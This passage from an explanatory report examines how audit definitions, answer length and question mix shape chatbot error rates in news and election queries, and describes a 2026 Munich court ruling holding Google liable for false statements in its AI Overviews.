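The error rate would be 10% if an audit counted only false answers, 45% if it counted any significant fault, and 22% under ISD's definition, which includes incomplete answers but not bad citations. All three figures would be correct, but a headline saying that chatbots are "wrong" 45% of the time would be inaccurate, because that figure includes faults other than false answers.

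Real audits show the same effect. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only 36% contained a factual error. The table gives a broader and a narrower figure from each audit.

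| Audit | Broader definition | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | 45% (any significant issue) | 20% (significant accuracy issue) |
| ISD, voting, in English | 29% (incomplete, outdated or inaccurate) | 12% (outdated or inaccurate) |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | 14% (outdated or inaccurate) | 6% (could mislead a voter) |
| Forum AI, elections | 90% (accuracy, bias or sources) | 36% (at least one factual error) |

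The two audits that counted outdated or inaccurate answers about voting found rates of 12% and 14%, although the products, questions and months differed. The rates are close partly by luck, since each is an average across good and bad chatbots. Still, about one answer in eight is a better estimate for questions of this kind than any of the larger numbers.

Answer length also matters if a single mistake makes an answer count as wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. A chatbot that writes longer answers can therefore score worse even if its claims are just as accurate.

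The mix of questions can matter even more. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong. Its error rate would be 8.5% on a test where one question in ten is hard, and 36.5% where nine in ten are. ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and it warns against treating its results as typical of the whole country. AA-Omniscience, which uses specialist questions and no search tool, is even less representative of what a chatbot's users see.

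### A court ruling on AI Overviews

Some false answers harm the people or companies they describe. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, searches for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, had produced overviews linking the publisher to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The overviews cited a law firm's warning, but the publisher said the information concerned other companies with which it had no connection.

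Google argued that it only displayed other websites' information automatically, so it should be liable only after someone had told it about an obvious violation. It also pointed to customers' online complaints about the publisher, and said the overview had since changed. The court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own content and not a mere search result, so Google couldn't rely on the protection EU law gives to search engines and companies that host other people's material.

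PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the overviews used their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left the victims without a legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, which supports the court on this point.

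The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported in June 2026 that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

The ruling is an interim injunction from one regional court, and it rests on a German right that protects a company's reputation. It helps people and businesses that a chatbot describes falsely, but it wouldn't help the Utah voter, because a wrong registration deadline doesn't damage anyone's reputation.
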